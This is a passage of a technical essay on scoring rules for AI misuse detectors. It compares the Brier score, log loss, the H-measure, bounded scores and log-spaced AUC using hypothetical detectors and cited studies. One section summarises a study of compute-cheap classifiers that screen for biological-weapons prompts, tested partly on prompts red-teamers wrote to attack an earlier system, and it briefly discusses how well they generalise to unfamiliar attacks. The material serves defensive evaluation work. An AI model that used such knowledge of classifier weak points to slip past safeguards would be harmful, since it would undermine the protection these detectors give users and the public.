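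Marwah and colleagues tested Cscore on five datasets, four of them about network attacks, phishing and card fraud. For each dataset they trained one model and set its threshold twice, once to maximise F1 and once to minimise Cscore. The Cscore threshold reduced the cost by 49% on average across cost ratios of 0.1 and 10. The reduction was about 65% at a ratio of 0.1 and 33% at 10, the more relevant ratio for a misuse detector. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Marwah and colleagues seem to have chosen and compared the thresholds on the same validation data, where the Cscore threshold can't have a higher cost than the F1 threshold.

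Cscore has no explicit term for prevalence, which Marwah and colleagues count as an advantage, but it uses precision, which depends on prevalence. If a team with r = 100 calculates Cscore with precision from the balanced benchmark, A at 1% FPR scores 30, B at 20% FPR scores 4.2 and flagging everything scores 1. Lower scores are better, so the team would conclude that it should block all traffic. With deployment precision, the same three policies score 40, 204 and 999, which makes A the best choice.

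Lombardo and colleagues build this correction into the weights. For a balanced benchmark and a deployment where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, r = 100 gives each harmful item a weight of 0.091 and each harmless item a weight of 0.909. They show that accuracy on a balanced test set agrees with cost at only one value of r, which is 999 in this deployment.

Lombardo and colleagues also tested how well a single average ratio works when the cost of an error varies from item to item. In simulations with customer data, weighted accuracy and the true total cost ranked outcomes similarly in almost all conditions. The rankings agreed less when about 2% of customers or fewer accounted for more than 60% of revenue. Harm from misuse may well be that concentrated. If it is, every rule based on a single r needs to be accompanied by separate results for the most severe requests.

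### The costs inside the Brier score and log loss

A team that can't name a single r may use a proper scoring rule, a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecast equals the true probability. The best-known examples are the Brier score and log loss (also called cross-entropy). Neither requires the team to choose a threshold or a cost, but each has cost weights built in.

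To see the weights, imagine one user for every cost share c between 0 and 1, each of whom flags a request when its score exceeds c. Suppose that a harmless request has a score of s. Every user whose c is below s flags it and pays c, which adds up to

∫ c dc from 0 to s = s² / 2.

If the request is harmful, every user whose c is above s misses it and pays 1 − c, which adds up to

∫ (1 − c) dc from s to 1 = (1 − s)² / 2.

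The Brier score averages s² over harmless items and (1 − s)² over harmful ones. It is therefore twice the average cost across these users, with every cost share weighted equally. Flores and colleagues trace this result to a 1966 paper.

Log loss comes from the same calculation with each user weighted by 1/(c(1 − c)). The integrals become −ln(1 − s) for a harmless item and −ln s for a harmful one. This weighting is uniform over the logarithm of r, so cost ratios from 100 to 1,000 get as much total weight as ratios from 1 to 10.

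The difference between the Brier score and log loss matters for rare harms. Suppose one model gives a harmful request a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.001. A user who considers a miss 300 times as bad as a false alarm (r = 300) flags requests above about 0.0033, so they catch the request with the first model and miss it with the second. The Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while the log losses are 4.6 and 6.9. But log loss also gives weight to values of r that no user holds. Lowering the score from 0.001 to 0.000001 adds another 6.9 to the penalty, though it would affect only users with r above about 1,000.

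### The H-measure

Hand's H-measure also averages costs over c, but uses the best threshold for each c instead of treating the scores as probabilities. It is

H = 1 − (average minimum loss of the classifier / average minimum loss without a classifier),

so 0 means that the classifier is no better than flagging everything or nothing, and 1 means that it makes no errors.

Hand's default weights for c follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, whose density, 6c(1 − c), peaks where the two errors cost the same and falls to zero at the extremes. Hand rejected weighting all values of c equally because that treats extreme cost ratios as if they were as likely as moderate ones. For problems where a miss is clearly worse, Hand suggested a lopsided distribution, but its peak is only at r = 3.

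Hand urged researchers to report a second H-measure with weights chosen for their own problem. Many asked for a better default instead, including one whose data had a positive class of 0.032%. In response, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* proposed a Beta(1 + prevalence, 2 − prevalence) distribution, which peaks at c = prevalence. When 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, the peak is at r = 999. On balanced data, the formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is somewhat flatter than the original weights, although the paper states that it reduces to them.

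The position of the peak is misleading because the distribution is very wide. The table shows how much weight each rule gives to different cost ratios, on a scale where one miss and one false alarm together cost 1:

| Cost ratio r | Brier score | H-measure, 2009 weights | H-measure, 2012 weights at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 to 10 | 41% | 48% | 58% |
| 10 to 100 | 8% | 2% | 15% |
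| Above 100 | 1% | 0.03% | 2% |

An evaluator who chose the 2012 weights because misses are rare and serious would still be giving half of the total weight to users who consider a miss less than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

When harm is rare, such users would not run a detector. At 1 harmful request in 1,000, flagging nothing gives a lower expected loss from errors than using A for any r below 14, and 93% of the Brier score's weight is on those values. With perfectly calibrated scores, A's Brier score in deployment is 0.000954 and B's is 0.000983, while giving every request a probability of 0.001 would score 0.000999. On the balanced benchmark, B scores better than A, with 0.095 against 0.118. The H-measure in deployment is 0.006 for A and 0.001 for B with the original weights, and about 0.07 and 0.02 with the revised ones. Both detectors look nearly worthless on these deployment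 scores, though A reduces the expected loss by 60% for a team with r = 100.

The H-measure fixes the fault that Hand found in AUC, but its original default weights are centred on equal costs. In Hand's bank example, the H-measure and AUC ranked two models in opposite orders. A bank that considers a bad loan 20 times as bad as a lost customer would still need to set its own weights to tell which model was better.

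The 2012 paper gives a formula for such weights, with one parameter for the most likely c and another, k, for how certain the researcher is. With the peak at r = 100 and k = 200, about 90% of the weight falls between r = 30 and r = 250. Flores and colleagues object that few practitioners could choose or defend a value for k, and suggest asking for the lowest and highest plausible thresholds instead.

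### When only a range is known

In 2017 Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that the Brier score does not measure whether a medical test is useful, because it averages over thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues, who defend the Brier score, reran the simulation behind this argument. A fifth of the patients had the disease, and the relevant thresholds were between 5% and 20%. Four of the eight policies they compared show the dispute (lower is better for both Brier scores):

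| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Brier score limited to 5%–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

For a doctor who treats at a 5% risk, the highly sensitive test is the best policy, but the ordinary Brier score ranks treating no one well ahead of it. Flores and colleagues accept this criticism but keep the Brier score's averaging and restrict it to the relevant thresholds. This puts the sensitive test first and treating no one last. The ranking then mostly matches net benefit at 5%. The main exception is treating everyone, which does well at a 5% threshold but has no net benefit at 20%.

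In the simulation, a model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than one labelled as underestimating risk (0.17 versus 0.15), though both have an AUC of 0.75. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so if the two models rank patients identically, the miscalibrated one cannot score better on average. The labels may therefore not describe the simulated scores accurately, but the argument about thresholds doesn't depend on them.

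The restricted score is easy to calculate. Let a be the cost share at the highest plausible r and b the cost share at the lowest. Raise every score below a to a, lower every score above b to b, and call the result s′. The average cost over cost shares from a to b is then the average over all items of

(s′² − a²) / (2(b − a)) for a harmless item, and

((1 − s′)² − (1 − b)²) / (2(b − a)) for a harmful one.

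The bounded log loss instead averages ln((1 − a)/(1 − s′)) over harmless items and ln(b/s′) over harmful ones, then divides by ln(highest r / lowest r). The paper's printed theorems omit the 2 in the Brier version and reverse the sign of the log loss, so code based on them needs both corrections. Both scores ignore differences that could not change a decision. For example, if every plausible user would let a request through at a probability of 0.0001, a model does not improve its score by lowering that probability to 0.00001.

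Flores and colleagues applied the bounded scores to models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines differ on whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, so r is between about 32 and 59. They trained two versions of one model, the second adjusted for decisions at a 2% threshold. The adjusted version had a much worse ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263, but a better bounded one, 0.000545 against 0.000662. Someone who chose by the ordinary score would have rejected the better version for this decision. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

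An apparently simpler option is to average net benefit over the range. Flores and colleagues object that this assigns the same value to every correctly treated patient, even when patients disagree about how bad the treatment is. For misuse detectors, the difference hardly matters, because averaging net benefit is the same as giving each cost share an extra weight of 1/(1 − c), which varies by at most 2% when r is 50 or more.

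The choice between the bounded Brier score and the bounded log loss can matter much more. Suppose a team agrees only that r is somewhere between 300 and 30,000. With calibrated scores and 1 harmful request in 1,000, the average losses per million requests, in units of roughly one miss, are:

| Bounded rule | Detector A | Detector B | Weight on r above 730 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 304 | 371 | 41% |
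| Log loss | 217 | 181 | 81% |

The first rule favours A and the second favours B, because B is the better detector only when r is above 730. With a range this wide, the team has to choose how to weight the values of r within it. Log loss is the better default when people's estimates of r differ by multiples, as they usually do for extreme harms, because it gives the range from 300 to 3,000 the same weight as the range from 3,000 to 30,000. But neither average settles the disagreement, so the team would do better to look at the cost curves and decide whether r is above 730. For a range such as 50 to 500, both rules favour A.

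### Calibration at the deployment prevalence

The Brier score, log loss and their bounded versions treat scores as probabilities, so the scores must be calibrated for the traffic the detector will run on. Flores and colleagues assume that prevalence is the same in testing and in use, but the prevalence in safety benchmarks rarely matches the prevalence in use.

If the scores of detectors A and B are calibrated on the balanced benchmark, neither detector gives any request a probability below 0.05. For r between 50 and 500, the relevant thresholds run from about 0.002 to 0.02, so the bounded rules clip every score to the same value. The two detectors therefore tie, and each gets the score of a policy that flags everything.

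The evaluator has to correct both the scores and the average. Dividing the odds of each score by 999, as described earlier, changes A's probabilities to about 0.065, 0.0005 and 0.0003, and B's to 0.038, 0.003 and 0.00005. In the average, harmful items should have a total weight of 0.001 instead of 0.5. With both corrections, the bounded Brier score is 0.00040 for A and 0.00070 for B.

A proper scoring rule penalises poor calibration as well as poor ranking. This is useful if customers will use the scores as they are, but less so if the operator plans to recalibrate them. The evaluator can separate the two penalties by recalibrating the scores on the test data without changing their order, then applying the rule again. The drop in loss is due to poor calibration, and the remaining loss is due to imperfect ranking. Flores and colleagues point out that AUC and expected calibration error, which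 many papers report together, can't be added together like these two losses because they have no common unit.

### A fixed number of reviews or a limit on false alarms

If reviewers can read exactly K flagged items, the detector that finds the most harmful ones is best at every cost ratio. Precision among the top K is the number of harmful items found divided by K, and recall is that number divided by the total number of harmful items, so both rank detectors in the same order. With 2,000 reviews per million requests, A has 6.5% precision and 13% recall, while B has 3.8% and 7.7%.

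K has to be a share of real traffic, not of the benchmark. Reviewing 0.2% of traffic gives an FPR of about 0.19% for either detector. Taking the top 0.2% of a balanced benchmark would set a far stricter threshold, because most of those items would be harmful.

When the limit is on false alarms instead, the rule is TPR at that FPR, which treats false alarms as harmless up to the limit and unacceptable beyond it. The ranking can depend on the limit. At 1% FPR, A catches 70% of harmful requests and B catches 40%, but at 15% FPR, A catches 77% and B catches 81%.

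If the limit is uncertain, the evaluator can use partial AUC, which averages TPR over a range of FPRs. Between 0.1% and 10% FPR, the average is about 0.69 for A and 0.50 for B. Flores and colleagues see no clear reason to average uniformly over FPR. They also show that limiting AUC to a range of thresholds instead would not remove Hand's objection, because the weights within that range would still depend on the classifier's own scores. They recommend the bounded Brier score or log loss. That advice suits a team that can state a range for r, but not one whose limit comes from a promise to customers.

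### Anthropic's log-spaced AUC

A uniform average over FPRs from 0.1% to 10% places 91% of its weight above 1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoided this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study for Anthropic. They plotted TPR against the logarithm of FPR and took the area over the same range, which gives FPRs from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as those from 1% to 10%.

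The study tested classifiers that need little compute to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. Some were probes on the activations of the language model being protected, some were made by retraining only its last layers, and others were separate, smaller models. The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that red-teamers had written to attack an earlier system.

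Cunningham and colleagues chose the log-spaced area because performance at low false positive rates (FPRs) determines whether a classifier is usable in production. They considered ordinary AUC unreliable at low FPRs, and the true positive rate (TPR) at a single FPR too noisy. Their metric is a compromise between the two.

On this metric, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.32. These are the average TPRs for an operator whose FPR limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale. Costs aren't explicit in the metric, but an operator minimising cost would use FPRs in this range only at certain cost ratios. With 1 harmful request in 1,000, half of A's weight corresponds to r of about 14 and half to about 1,900. For B the two values are 25 and 340, so the weights still depend on the classifier, as they do in AUC. The metric ranks A first, which is right for a team with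 r = 100 but wrong for one with r = 2,000.

The range also doesn't carry over directly to real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' harmless test prompts included OR-bench, which has many prompts that only seem harmful, and they expected far more false alarms on it than in typical use. An FPR of 1% in their tests may therefore correspond to a much lower rate among ordinary users.

Log-spaced AUC and validation log loss ranked the study's classifiers differently. Retraining a single layer of the largest model gave a log-spaced AUC close to that of a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size, with a small fraction of the compute. But such partly retrained classifiers had a much higher log loss on validation data, similar to that of far smaller models that did much worse on the test. Choosing by validation loss would have ruled out one of the best designs in the study.

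The metric alone may not explain this. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on prompts like those used in training, and the log-spaced AUC on test prompts meant to differ from them. They suggest that classifiers built on a larger model generalise better to unfamiliar attacks, which the loss on familiar prompts would not show. Differences in calibration, or in the FPRs each metric emphasises, could also contribute. Computing both metrics on both sets of prompts would separate these explanations.

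They also tested pairs of classifiers, in which one that uses little compute screens all prompts and passes suspicious ones to one that uses more. They judged each first-stage classifier by the log-spaced AUC of the whole pair at a given amount of compute. This is better than scoring the first stage alone, because its false alarms only trigger a second check, while the harmful prompts it misses are never checked again.

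### How many harmless items a low FPR requires

Estimates at low FPRs depend on few false alarms. If a detector raises none on 3,000 harmless prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its FPR is about 0.1% (3 divided by the number of prompts). A service that receives a million harmless requests a day could therefore still have about 1,000 false alarms daily.

Recall at a fixed FPR has the same problem, because the highest-scoring harmless prompts determine the threshold. Detector A's recall at an FPR of 0.1% is 7%. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold so that 3 of 3,000 harmless prompts exceed it. The true FPR could be from about 0.02% to 0.29%, and A's recall at those rates ranges from 1.4% to 20%. Adding harmful prompts would not narrow this range. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value requires about 96 false alarms, and so about 96,000 harmless prompts.

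Harmless prompts are easy to collect when harm is rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, an unlabelled sample of traffic is 99.9% harmless, and the share that a detector flags is close to its FPR. For detector A at 1% FPR, that share would be 1.07%. This slightly overestimates the FPR, which is the safer error for a company that must keep its FPR below a limit. Measuring the miss rate still requires labelled data.

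Averaging over a range of FPRs reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. In the log-spaced AUC, half the weight falls below 1% FPR, where a classifier raises at most ten false alarms on a test set of 1,000 harmless prompts.

### What papers report

Judging by Flores and colleagues' survey of 2,610 papers from 2024, few researchers choose metrics based on how people will use the classifier's decisions. Among papers with binary classifiers, 56% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, 79% reported AUC, 34% accuracy and 28% the area under the precision-recall curve. Brier scores and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

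Flores and colleagues argue that most real decisions are independent of one another and have uncertain thresholds, a situation that suits neither accuracy nor AUC. Their survey's counts are probably about right but not exact, because a small language model read the papers, a stronger one checked those it had identified, and people checked only a handful. The claim about independent decisions is less well supported, because they left the models' classification of decisions out of the published counts. Few of the papers are likely to concern safety classifiers, so the survey describes the wider field's habits.

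### Matching the rule to the deployment

The table gives a rule for each situation and the detector it selects when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

| What the evaluator knows | Scoring rule | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| The cost ratio r | Expected cost or net benefit | A at r = 100, B at r = 2,000 |
| A range for r | Cost curves over the range, or a bounded Brier score or log loss if one number is necessary | A for 50 to 500; for 300 to 30,000, it depends on the weighting |
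| The number of flags reviewers can read | Precision or recall among that number | A for 2,000 per million |
| A firm limit on false alarms | TPR at that FPR | A at 1%, B at 15% |
| A rough limit on false alarms | Partial or log-spaced AUC over the plausible range | A for 0.1% to 10% |
| Error rates only, because the classifier returns only a verdict | Expected cost at each end of the range for r | Depends on each detector's fixed threshold |
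| Nothing about how anyone will use the scores | AUC, as a measure of ranking only | B |

Whichever rule an evaluator uses, readers with different costs can redo the comparison if the report includes:

- the action that a flag triggers, and the value or range of r for that action
- the prevalence expected in deployment, and the evidence for it
- the numbers of misses and false alarms at the threshold in use and at several others, with the numbers of harmful and harmless items
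- the expected cost at both ends of the range for r, beside the costs of flagging nothing and flagging everything
- a confidence interval for every low FPR, and for any recall measured at one
- the data and prevalence used to calibrate the scores, if the rule treats them as probabilities
- separate miss rates for the most severe harms
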